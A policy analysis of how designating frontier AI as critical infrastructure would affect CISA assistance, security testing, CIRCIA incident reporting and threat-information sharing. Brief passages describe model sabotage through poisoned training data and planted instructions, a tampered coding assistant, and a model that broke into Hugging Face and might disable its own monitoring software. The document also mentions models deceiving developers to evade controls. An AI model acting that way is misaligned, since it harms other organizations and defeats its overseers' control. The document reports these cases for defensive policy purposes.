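Frontier developers could be better partners than most, because there are only a few of them and each has a great deal to lose from a theft. Coordination would therefore plausibly help. It is less clear that they need a designation to coordinate, since they can already join the information technology sector's industry bodies.

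### Theft and the words "incapacity or destruction"

The four criteria don't resolve the main conceptual difficulty, which is that stealing a model's weights leaves the developer's own copy running. It therefore isn't obvious how the risk of theft could make the weights critical infrastructure. Of the three main answers, only one fits the statute well.

A thief could use a stolen model to do serious harm, for instance by finding flaws in the software that runs power plants. That risk is a reason to protect model weights, but it does not fit the definition of critical infrastructure. Although the harm could be debilitating, the system that stopped working would be the power plant, which is already critical infrastructure. CISA's guidance treats attacks that use AI as a risk to the sectors under attack. If the possibility of misuse were enough, a file of instructions for making a biological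 weapon would count as critical infrastructure, even though the country would lose nothing if someone deleted it.

Another answer is that an intruder who can copy a model may also be able to sabotage it. Attackers could corrupt its training data or plant hidden instructions that make it write insecure code. Customers might not notice that anything was wrong, because the model would stay online and its answers vary from one request to the next anyway.

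This is closer to what Congress wrote. A water plant that pumps contaminated water is still running, but it can't do its job, and it is reasonable to call that incapacity. A court might read the term more narrowly and require that the system stop. Even then, the developer would probably have to withdraw the model once it discovered the sabotage, and customers would lose the service.

In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and Amazon distributed them in the official product. The compromised extension had 964,000 installations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. The attacker altered the tool around the model rather than the model's weights, but the case shows how sabotage could reach many customers through a trusted supplier. Sabotage is a different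 crime from theft, however, and a thief who wants to go unnoticed has good reason not to alter the original model.

The remaining argument is that theft of a model's weights would end the United States' lead in an important technology. The definition of critical infrastructure covers "national economic security", so a large enough loss of advantage might count as a debilitating impact. But the impact must come from the incapacity or destruction of an asset, and copying the weights leaves the originals intact. Supporters would have to argue that the asset is exclusive control of the weights, which copying destroys. That reading would make any sufficiently valuable trade secret critical infrastructure. Securing the weights may also do too little to protect the lead, since distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights.

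The reason for designating an industry is better kept separate from the work that follows designation. Defense contractors make equipment that the military cannot do without, which is reason enough to designate them as critical infrastructure, but the government also worries about spies copying their designs. Similarly, theft of nuclear materials is a central concern in a sector that also includes power reactors.

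Federal law supports this reading. According to the Department of Homeland Security's 2021 report, Congress told lead agencies to recommend measures against the consequences of "destruction, compromise, and disruption". "Compromise" easily covers the theft of model weights. If frontier AI qualified because an outage or sabotage would be debilitating, its lead agency could therefore also work on theft, whether or not developers had to report it.

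This approach relies entirely on disruption, the least certain of the four criteria. Officials who justified a designation by pointing to outages might also put keeping services running ahead of protecting model weights.

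## What designation would change in CISA's help and security testing

A frontier AI developer can already ask CISA for almost everything that supporters hope designation would bring. Designation might give its requests higher priority, but the developer would still have no right to receive help, and CISA would still need the developer's permission to test its defenses.

CISA gives most of this help under 6 U.S.C. 659 (official text on govinfo, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*). A center inside the agency provides technical assistance, advice on risk and help with incidents "upon request" to federal and non-federal entities. Private companies are non-federal entities, so an AI developer qualifies whether or not its industry is designated. Two related laws are narrower. 6 U.S.C. 652, also on govinfo, covers owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and 6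 U.S.C. 655 (CounselStack, *Enhancement of Federal and non-Federal cybersecurity*) covers private owners of "critical information systems". Companies have to ask for help under these laws too.

A company can ask CISA for help, but the agency doesn't have to provide it. Congress left that decision to the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion", and helping one company doesn't oblige CISA to help another. This is true even for power companies, whose sector has been designated critical infrastructure for many years.

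Designation could matter more for priority. CyberScoop reports that it influences how agencies divide limited resources, although Congress told CISA to rank its work by level of risk, as far as practicable, which is not the same as ranking it by sector. Section 659 may explain this influence. The center has a federal official for coordination with each sector. It is also supposed to work with the sectors' industry councils and, when appropriate, tailor threat information to each sector. An AI sector would therefore have someone inside CISA to argue for it, while a subsector might have to share the official who handles information technology.

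### Five kinds of help

| Help | Main legal basis | Can a developer get it now? | Must the company consent? | What designation would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | 6 U.S.C. 659 | Yes, on request | Yes, to enroll | Clearer eligibility |
| Penetration and red-team tests | 6 U.S.C. 659 | Yes, if CISA agrees | Yes | Perhaps priority |
| Incident response | 6 U.S.C. 659 | Yes, if CISA agrees | Yes | Perhaps priority |
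| Threat briefings | 6 U.S.C. 655 and 659 | Yes, if CISA agrees | Yes, since attendance is voluntary | A lead agency that passes on warnings |
| Security clearances for staff | Executive Orders 13549 and 13636 | Some staff, with a federal sponsor | Yes, each employee must apply | Clearer eligibility |

Vulnerability scanning uses software to check an organization's internet-facing systems for known flaws, such as missing updates. CISA aims its free services, including this one, at critical infrastructure organizations, so a developer that wants them now has to present itself as part of the information technology sector. Designation would remove any doubt that the developer qualifies. The benefit would be modest, because a scan from outside reveals little about the internal servers where a developer keeps its model weights.

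A penetration test goes further, with testers trying to break into agreed systems and reporting the flaws they used. In a red-team test, they imitate a real attacker pursuing a goal, often without warning the staff responsible for catching them. CISA does this for companies as well as agencies. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes findings that CISA released in August from its assessments of two critical infrastructure organizations.

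Congress requires CISA to maintain incident response teams that can trace an intruder's activity, help restore services and recommend fixes. The Secretary of Homeland Security may add private specialists to a team, but only with the approval of the company being helped. In an emergency, the Secretary can give a company temporary access to CISA's center, whether or not its industry is a designated sector. After a theft of model weights, a response team could work out how the thief got in and whether he is still in the network, but it couldn't get the stolen copy back.

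Designation would probably add most to threat briefings. A developer can already ask for warnings and analysis, but a lead agency would have a standing duty to pass threat intelligence to its sector. Frontier developers have their own security teams and don't need many more alerts about common malware. They would gain more from knowing which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal their model weights and how those services operate, and much of that information is classified.

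Some of their employees would therefore need clearances. Executive Order 13549 set up a program in 2010 for sharing classified information with people outside the federal government, including private companies. In Executive Order 13636, Obama told the Secretary of Homeland Security to speed up clearances for staff of critical infrastructure owners and operators, giving priority to companies listed under section 9. Designation would make it easier for a developer to show that it is a critical infrastructure owner or operator, but the explicit priority goes to listed companies. A clearance doesn't entitle anyone to a particular briefing, because officials still decide who needs to know what.

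### The Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program

Designation probably would not open access to federal systems such as Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), although CyberScoop reports that it would. Federal News Network's *The cyber strategy for America* (2026), a commentary on federal cybersecurity, describes CDM as a way to see security data from across the civilian agencies in one place. The government uses CDM to monitor its own networks, and designation would not make an AI developer a federal agency, just as it does not make a bank one.

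Section 659 separately allows CISA's help to include continuous monitoring, but Congress mentioned this only for critical infrastructure entities with industrial control systems that support national critical functions. These are the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. They include the controllers for a data center's cooling and power, but not a cluster of AI chips.

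The owner of an AI data center could ask CISA for monitoring, and designation would strengthen its claim to be a critical infrastructure entity. CISA would then look for attempts to shut down the chillers, not for theft of the model weights.

CyberScoop also lists free cybersecurity software as a benefit, but at least some of that software is available to everyone. For example, CISA's Cyber Security Evaluation Tool, which helps an organization assess its own defenses, is open source, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive.

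### What CISA could not make a developer do

Designation would not let CISA inspect a developer, set its security standards or test its defenses against its will. When Congress wrote CISA's cybersecurity center into law in 2014, it said the law gave the Department of Homeland Security no new authority to regulate the cybersecurity of private critical infrastructure or set standards for it. Congress repeated this when it expanded the center's powers in 2021. According to govinfo's notes to section 659, neither law requires a private company to ask for CISA's help or follow its advice.

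Those provisions limit only the laws they belong to, so Congress could still give an agency power over AI developers, even in the same bill that created an AI sector. The outside audits in the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies are voluntary and don't depend on designation.

Apart from incident reporting, CISA's main power of compulsion is a narrow administrative subpoena. CISA can use it when it finds a device or system on the internet with a specific security flaw, has reason to believe the flaw relates to critical infrastructure, and can't identify the owner. It can then demand identifying information, typically from the internet provider. Congress limited each subpoena to basic subscriber details, such as a name and address, for no more than 20 devices or systems, and excluded phones, home computers and home routers.

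CISA must notify the owner within seven days of receiving the details and explain that dealing with the agency is voluntary. The owner can leave the flaw unfixed. If the provider ignores the subpoena, CISA can ask the Attorney General to enforce it in court.

CISA's subpoena power might help it trace a forgotten test server with a security flaw to an AI developer, and designation could make it easier to argue that the flaw relates to critical infrastructure. But CISA couldn't use a subpoena to obtain the developer's security plans or model weights, and it couldn't issue one at all if it already knew who owned the server. A cloud company that also trains models is more likely to receive a subpoena about one of its customers than to be the owner CISA is looking for.

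CISA's binding directives are orders to federal agencies, and designation would not extend them to an AI developer's own network. CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026) reported in June that a new directive would change which software flaws agencies fix first, giving more weight to whether a system is exposed to the internet and whether attackers can automate an attack on it. A developer could adopt the same rules, but CISA couldn't order it to. If the developer ran a system for an agency, the agency might need its help to comply, and the developer's obligation to help would come from their contract.

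### A test against a foreign intelligence service

Suppose a developer wants CISA to test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of its newest model. Without designation, the developer would start by submitting a request. A CISA form for requesting "Enterprise Assessment Services" appears in omb.report's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*. The developer would describe itself as part of the information technology sector and explain the possible consequences of a theft. CISA would weigh the request against others and could refuse it, and the developer couldn't challenge the refusal in court.

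If CISA accepted, the two sides would agree on which systems the testers could enter and what they had to leave alone. Without that agreement, the test would be a break-in. If the weights were on rented servers, the testers would probably need the cloud company's permission as well. They might start by sending a phishing email to an employee, then try to reach the servers that store the weights. Afterward they would report how far they got, and the developer could decide whether to fix the problems.

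After designation, a developer would still have to request a test, consent to it and accept the director's decision. The lead agency could support the request, which might move it up the queue. Listing the developer as a systemically important entity would give it a more direct claim to priority. But a developer that preferred not to know how weak its defenses were could still avoid a test by not requesting one.

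Even if CISA agrees to test a developer's security, the test might not show whether the developer could withstand the best foreign intelligence services. CISA's red-team work on two infrastructure organizations doesn't establish that its standard tests imitate such attackers. The 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights describes its most capable class of attacker as roughly equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a single operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion. A few testers working for a few months can't reproduce that, and they wouldn't normally bribe an employee or tamper with chips before delivery, as a spy service might.

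The test would therefore be more informative if the developer failed it. If a small team reached the weights by ordinary methods, a major intelligence service almost certainly could too. Passing would show only that the developer could stop a small team.

CISA could arrange a harder test under existing law. Section 659 includes representatives of the intelligence agencies in CISA's center and directs the center to seek expertise from the national laboratories. The Secretary can also give the response teams any other capabilities the Secretary considers appropriate. With the developer's agreement, CISA could plausibly build a test around the methods that foreign intelligence services use. CISA would need enough people with the right skills and would have to decide to commit their time to one company.

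### Fewer staff and fewer services

CISA is short of such people. It lost about a third of its staff during the first year of Trump's second term, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said the agency was "about half-staffed" relative to its needs and promised to fill about 600 jobs.

In June, acting director Nick Andersen told reporters that CISA was trying to hire 329 people and would make 182 job offers by the end of the month. By September, about 250 recruits meant to rebuild core teams were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). Even 600 new employees might not make up for the experience CISA lost, especially if developers need specialists in protecting AI systems.

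Funding for these jobs is also uncertain. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reports that Trump's budget for fiscal year 2027 would give CISA about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025, with large cuts to its Cybersecurity Division. Congress has softened such cuts before, reducing an earlier request for $495 million in cuts to about $300 million. For now the government is running on temporary funding that expires on December 11.

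James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told McKay that CISA was no longer functional. The agency published new red-team findings in August, so that seems too strong, but some companies report getting little from it. In Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025), Michael Daniel, who runs the industry group Cyber Threat Alliance, said that many regional employees had left, which could weaken incident response. Some infrastructure operators had heard nothing from the agency for months.

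In August 2026, CISA also told its regional staff to stop performing six kinds of free assessment, as Cybersecurity Dive first reported. In these assessments, CISA advisers interviewed infrastructure operators about subjects such as ransomware, suppliers and how they handle intrusions, then helped them produce a report with recommendations. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency was retiring older questionnaires to reduce redundancy. It now directs operators to its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, which include their own questionnaire.

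Jeff Greene, who used to run CISA's Cybersecurity Division, disputed that the goals could replace the old assessments. In his view, the assessments measured how secure an organization was, while the goals helped it decide where to focus. *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments* (Healey, 2026) argues that the government must replace the assessments with something better.

Frontier developers lose little from this cut. The six assessments were mostly guided interviews, and a company with its own security department can do that work itself or pay someone else to do it. The cut did not include scanning, red-team tests or incident response. Operators that can't afford a private substitute will struggle. Lewis described small water utilities with about 12 employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time.

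If designation gave AI developers priority for everything CISA does, other organizations would have to wait longer, including some that can't get help elsewhere. That is a good argument against such broad priority. Developers can buy scans and ordinary penetration tests, but they have a much better claim to help that only the government can give, such as classified intelligence about who is trying to steal from them.

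### From sectors to assets

Andersen wants CISA to prioritize specific functions rather than whole sectors or companies, then work with each company to protect the assets those functions depend on. In June he criticized the section 9 list because companies learned that they were critical but not which of their functions mattered. He gave the example of a bank, whose system for bulk payments matters far more to the country than one of its branches.

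This approach could suit frontier AI well. The servers that hold an unreleased model's weights need much more protection than the developer's billing system, and CISA could prioritize them without waiting for a new sector. But Andersen doesn't seem to count AI itself among the most important assets. According to GovCIO Media, he described AI as derived from critical infrastructure and said the things that make it work, such as data centers and communications, are "probably critical". If CISA followed that view, it might protect data centers and neglect the weights inside them. A presidential designation of frontier developers could correct this, though it would rely on CISA, whose leader has been moving away from sectors.

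*CISA 2030*, the 10-page strategy that CISA published on October 26, 2026, does little to settle what designation would change. According to *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026), it mostly reaffirms roles that CISA already had. *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) notes that the plan mentions AI only briefly. CISA intends to lead national analysis and coordination on securing new technologies, including quantum computing and "superintelligence", the administration's term for AI. *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the agency will use infrastructure data to direct resources where they can do the most good, and will equip advisers across its ten regional offices.

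The plan's timetable may matter more to developers than its goals do. CISA is due to start reviewing its core services by late December 2026 and then spend 180 days acting on the results, with a progress report after a year. If the government designated frontier AI in early 2027, developers would be asking for help while CISA was still deciding which services to keep.

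## What designation would change in incident reporting

The largest frontier developers will probably have to report serious cyberattacks to the government whether or not anyone designates AI as critical infrastructure. CIRCIA applies to companies in the existing sectors, and its draft rule would cover OpenAI, for example, on at least two grounds. No company has to report under CIRCIA yet, because Congress left the starting date to CISA's final rule, which is late.

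CISA published its proposed rule on April 4, 2024, and Congress gave it 18 months to finish. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security added to the delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The rule was still under review on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026), and no news of its publication had appeared by early December. The review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until December 30.

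The text of the final rule isn't public, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The best guides to it are the proposed rule and the statute, which CISA can't change. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Covington & Burling lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) expect the requirements to stay largely the same.

### How reporting would work

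The U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), the statute, defines a covered entity as an organization in a critical infrastructure sector that also meets a definition CISA writes. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover a company in one of these sectors if it is too big to count as a small business or if it meets any one of a list of industry-specific criteria.

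A covered entity would have to report a "substantial" cyber incident, meaning one that leads to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems or networks
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business
- unauthorized access through a compromised supplier, cloud provider or other company that hosts its data

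A developer wouldn't have to report near misses, or break-ins that the system's owner asked for, such as successful red-team tests.

These criteria fit the theft of model weights much better than the statutory definition of critical infrastructure does. Copying the weights is a loss of confidentiality, even if the developer's copy keeps running. Fein and colleagues point out that the affected system doesn't have to be critical infrastructure itself.

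The company has 72 hours to report, starting when it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was otherwise too minor to report. It must update CISA promptly when it learns substantial new information. Under the proposed rule, it would also have to keep its logs, samples of malicious software and messages from the attackers for at least two years.

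In its report, the company would describe what it knew at the time about the affected systems, the flaws the attackers used, the defenses in place and the kinds of information taken. CISA would then have 24 hours to make the information available to the appropriate lead agencies and other federal agencies. Designation could make a small difference here by giving a new AI sector's lead agency a claim to developers' reports, unless that agency were CISA, which would already have them.

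Congress gave the reports strong legal protection. They are exempt from freedom of information laws, and filing one doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing a report or use the report as evidence in court. Regulators generally can't use information they obtained only through a report to take action against the company, but prosecutors can use it in cases of espionage or trade secret theft, among other crimes.

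These protections don't extend to the incident itself. A customer whose data leaked could still sue the developer and demand its ordinary security logs.

If CISA suspects that a covered entity has failed to report, it can ask the company for information. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. A company that still refuses risks punishment for contempt. Information that CISA gets by subpoena doesn't have the legal protections of a report, and the agency can pass it to prosecutors and regulators.

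Congress set no fine for simply missing the deadline. Losing federal contracts may be a bigger threat to a developer with government customers. The proposal would require CISA's director to refer violations that might justify barring a company from federal contracts to the official who handles those cases.

Developers can already report voluntarily. Congress extended the protections to voluntary reports, but the ban on lawsuits is less certain for now because it refers to reports that conform to the unfinished rule. CISA has expanded its incident form to collect more detail on attackers' methods, according to Mascellino.

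### Whether OpenAI would be a covered entity

For the rule to cover OpenAI, the company would first have to be in a critical infrastructure sector. CISA interprets this condition broadly, relying on the descriptions in each sector's plan, which include restaurants in food and agriculture and funeral homes in healthcare. CISA also rejected requests to limit the rule to owners and operators of critical infrastructure, so OpenAI could be covered without running anything vital to the country. It develops software and sells computing services, so it would have trouble arguing that it was outside the information technology sector.

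OpenAI would easily meet the size test. The Small Business Administration sets a ceiling for small businesses in each industry, based on either annual revenue or number of employees. For software publishers, the ceiling is tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue, and OpenAI takes in billions.

OpenAI would probably also qualify through its federal sales. One of the proposed criteria for information technology covers any company that "knowingly provides or supports" such products or services to the federal government, with no minimum contract value. In June 2025, the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Two months later, the General Services Administration announced that federal agencies could buy ChatGPT for $1. Either arrangement would meet this criterion while OpenAI was supplying the service.

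Another criterion covers software with "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources". OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, arguably qualifies because it can run commands on a programmer's computer. The argument for including a chatbot that only answers questions in a web browser is weaker.

Many participants in CISA's June 2026 town halls wanted the agency to drop the size test. Without that test, OpenAI would still be covered through its federal sales, but a large developer with no government customers might not be covered if it sold only access to a chatbot.

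The proposal could already miss some small companies. A laboratory with 80 researchers, an unreleased model worth stealing, no products and no federal contracts could count as a small business, since the ceiling for many research companies is around a thousand employees. It would also meet none of the technology criteria. A foreign intelligence service could copy the model's weights without triggering any duty to report under CIRCIA.

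CISA could close this gap by adding a criterion that covers companies training models above a certain computing threshold. Congress told CISA to consider how likely attackers, including foreign countries, are to target a type of organization, which is a good reason to include these companies. CISA wouldn't need a designation to do this, because the companies could already count as part of the information technology sector.

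### Whether a new sector would need a new rule

In CIRCIA, Congress defined a covered entity as one in a sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21" (PPD-21). Biden replaced that directive with NSM-22 less than four weeks after CISA published its proposal, but a later edition of the U.S. Code still refers to PPD-21. The change probably didn't remove anyone from CIRCIA's coverage, since a President can't amend a statute and both documents list the same 16 sectors.

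A seventeenth sector would be harder to fit into CIRCIA, which refers to PPD-21. Courts often read a reference to a specific document as meaning the version that existed when Congress passed the law. An earlier law on reviewing the list of sectors, *Sector Risk Management Agencies* in the U.S. Code, supports reading CIRCIA that way. In that law Congress referred to PPD-21 and "any successor or related document", but it left those words out of CIRCIA a year later.

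CISA could reply that PPD-21 allowed the Secretary of Homeland Security to approve changes to the sectors, so Congress must have expected the list to change. This argument is reasonable, but probably the weaker one.

If the list of 16 sectors is fixed, a company in a new AI sector would have to report only if it also belonged to one of those 16. Frontier developers already do, so creating the sector would not change whether CIRCIA covers them. If frontier AI were instead made a subsector of information technology, it would not matter whether the list is fixed.

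If courts allowed the list of sectors to grow, large companies in the new sector could become covered entities without a new rule, because the proposed size test applies to any critical infrastructure sector and the rule's text doesn't list the sectors. Adding a special criterion for smaller AI companies would still take a new rule. Congress requires CISA to publish a proposal and take public comments before amending the original rule, on which CISA has already spent more than four years.

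### A theft and a ransom payment, day by day

Suppose the final rule is in force by June 2027 and matches the proposal. An intruder uses malicious software to copy a covered developer's model weights, then demands money not to publish them.

| Date | What happens | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, June 1, 9 a.m. | Staff notice an unusually large transfer from a server that holds the weights | Investigate; a mere suspicion does not start the clock |
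| Wednesday, June 2, 2 p.m. | Logs show that someone copied the weights | Start preserving records; the 72 hours begin |
| Friday, June 4 | The thief demands a ransom | Keep the messages |
| Saturday, June 5, 2 p.m. | The 72 hours end | File the first report by this time |
| Monday, June 7, 4 p.m. | The developer pays | The 24 hours begin |
| Tuesday, June 8, 4 p.m. | The 24 hours end | Report the payment in a supplemental report by this time |
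| June 8, 2029 | Two years have passed since a supplemental report filed at the deadline | Records may go, if no later report was required |

The hardest judgment comes between Tuesday and Wednesday. The standard is reasonable belief, so a developer that waited for near certainty that the thief had copied a complete model could report too late. The developer could report the theft on Saturday and answer remaining questions later. If it had paid a ransom before Saturday's deadline, it could have reported the theft and the payment in one filing.

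The developer would have to report the ransom amount, the payment instructions and whether the thief returned the data. But returned data proves very little, because the thief could have kept a copy. CISA could warn other developers about the method of attack without naming the victim. CIRCIA wouldn't require the developer to tell its customers or the public.

The ransom deadline would be less clear if an insider stole the weights. CISA's proposed definition of a ransomware attack involves malicious or unauthorized code, "or another digital mechanism", and a purpose of extortion. That might not cover an employee who copied the weights with his normal access and only later decided to demand money. The developer would still have to report the theft within 72 hours, but it could argue that the separate 24-hour rule for reporting ransom payments didn't apply.

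None of the deadlines in this example depends on designating AI.

### Attacks that fit the definitions badly

A rival that copies a model by distillation doesn't access the model's weights, and it trains on answers that the developer sells. If the rival used ordinary paid accounts, the developer would struggle to show that anyone had compromised its systems "without lawful authority". CISA's related definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. That definition doesn't decide what companies must report, but it suggests that distillation through ordinary accounts is outside the reporting rule.

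Distillation might be reportable if a rival broke into customers' accounts to send the queries, since that would involve unauthorized access, or if a flood of queries disrupted the service. But a careful rival could copy many of a model's abilities without doing either. Voluntary reporting may not fill the gap, because Congress's protections for voluntary reports apply to cyber incidents and ransom payments. If distillation is neither, a developer that reports it may not get those protections. CIRCIA therefore probably wouldn't give the government a reliable count of how often distillation happens.

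Whether a developer must report poisoned training data may depend on how the attacker poisoned it. If an intruder enters the developer's network and alters the data there, the developer has suffered a loss of integrity, which it must report if substantial. If the attacker instead plants misleading pages on public websites, the developer's own software collects them without a break-in, but the finished model may still contain a hidden flaw. That could count as a loss of integrity in the developer's systems, but CISA would need to clarify whether it does.

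Poisoned data can also take a long time to identify. A model can behave badly for ordinary reasons, so a developer might take months to conclude that someone had tampered with its training, if it ever did. The 72-hour reporting period would start only then. In the meantime, customers could keep using the model, and CISA would have no report on which to base a warning.

CIRCIA is least suited to incidents in which a developer's own model breaks into another company's systems. In July 2026, a developer's model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Congress required the covered entity that "experienced" an incident to report it, which in a case like this means the company the model entered rather than the developer. That company would have to report only if it is a covered entity and the harm is substantial.

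The developer probably wouldn't have to report its model's intrusion into another organization's systems unless the model had also compromised the developer's own systems, for instance by disabling the software that monitored it. The victim would know which of its servers the intruder had reached but might not know that the intruder was an AI model. The developer would have the records of what the model did and what instructions it had received.

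CISA could ask the developer for those records but might not be able to compel it to hand them over. CIRCIA lets CISA subpoena covered entities that it suspects of failing to report their own incidents. The exception for security testing doesn't help the developer, because it applies only when the owner of the affected system asked for the test.

Creating an AI sector wouldn't solve this problem, because the developer would be a covered entity but would not have to report anything. Congress would have to add a duty to report harm that a company's model does to others. Until then, CISA could ask for voluntary reports, but a developer facing a lawsuit from the victim would have a reason to refuse.

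### Duplication, cost and sensitive reports

CISA estimates that its proposed incident reporting rule may cover 316,000 organizations by 2033 and cost about $1.4 billion to comply with, or roughly $4,400 per organization over the whole period, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024) puts the combined cost to the public and private sectors at more than $2.6 billion and the number of reports CISA expects at over 200,000.

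The average cost of reporting would be very small for a frontier developer. The demand on its security staff's time would matter more, since they would have to write a report while trying to remove an intruder. CISA responds that companies can file what they know within 72 hours and add the rest later. That seems fair for an initial warning, though each update also takes work.

Duplication is a more serious objection for many industries. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. A federal council reviewed 52 existing or proposed reporting requirements in 2023, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. In 2026, GAO held its third panel on the subject.

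Congress exempted companies that already report substantially similar information to another federal agency in a similar time. But that agency must first have an agreement with CISA to share the reports, and Fein and colleagues note that CISA's proposal didn't identify any existing requirement that would qualify. At the town halls, CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but didn't commit to making the exemption easier to qualify for. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Until the rule's text is public, outsiders can't tell how well it fits them.

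The objection is weaker for a company that mainly develops AI, because it has fewer specialized federal regulators than a bank or a utility. Its reporting duties may still overlap. Many defense contractors must already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, which makes that requirement a good candidate for a sharing agreement. A publicly traded developer must also disclose material incidents to investors. Designation wouldn't add another federal report unless Congress gave the new lead agency power to require one.

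Commenters have also told CISA that its definition would flood it with reports of low-impact incidents, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. If the agency is understaffed, it might then take too long to recognize the importance of a stolen frontier model. Congress requires CISA to check reports immediately for links to an ongoing threat, but it can't guarantee that the agency will have enough analysts.

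Security is a better reason for developers to object. A database of victims' defenses and unfixed flaws would be a target for spies. Congress requires CISA to protect the reports at least to the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, which isn't the highest level. A detailed account of how someone reached a frontier model's weights probably deserves more protection than that. Town hall participants raised the same general concern, and CISA said it was willing to hear ways to narrow what the reports must contain.

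### California's incident reports

California already requires some incident reports from frontier developers under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not their industry is critical infrastructure. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

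California's definition focuses on physical harm and dangerous behavior by models. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer in the June 2027 example would have to report to CISA but not to California. Unlike CIRCIA, California's law requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

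A model's break-in at another company could still fall outside both laws. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the model stole data without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report the theft to either government.

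## What designation would change in information sharing

Designation would mainly give AI developers a more settled place in the meetings and briefings where companies and agencies share information. The main law that protects companies when they share cyber threat data covers AI developers with or without designation. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and designation wouldn't renew it.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

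A company that finds signs of an attack has several reasons to keep quiet. A customer might sue over data in the records it shares, a regulator might use the disclosure against it, and competitors that exchange information can face antitrust liability. Congress tried to remove these obstacles with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the law protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other.

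The law applies to any "private entity", which includes corporations, nonprofits and individuals. The entity doesn't have to belong to a sector or own critical infrastructure, so Anthropic has the same protection as a power company.

Companies can share "cyber threat indicators", meaning the information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of an attacker's server or a method of getting past a defense. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. The information it gives the government is exempt from freedom of information laws and keeps its trade secret protection. Regulators generally can't use it to take action against the company.

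With narrow exceptions, a company that shares information with the government is protected from lawsuits only if it uses the process DHS runs. A developer that took its evidence directly to the National Security Agency (NSA) or the White House might not have that protection. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House has left CISA, which is part of DHS, out of the task force that works with developers, so this could easily happen. A developer could avoid the problem by also sending its evidence through DHS.

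The 2015 law fits the theft of model weights well, since Congress meant it to cover information about an intruder's tools and methods. It fits distillation less well because, as with CIRCIA, conduct that only violates consumer terms of service doesn't count as a threat. A rival that distilled a model through ordinary paid accounts might therefore fall outside the law. The antitrust protection also doesn't allow competitors to exchange customer lists, so a developer warning rivals about suspicious accounts would have to choose carefully what to send.

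Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but he still wants Congress to add distillation attacks to them. That change would help developers more than designation would, because it would settle what they can safely share with each other.

### Whether the law is in force

The 2015 law is in force as of early December 2026, but it is due to expire on December 11 under its latest extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. Congress has since let it lapse twice and revived it through short extensions attached to funding bills (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*).

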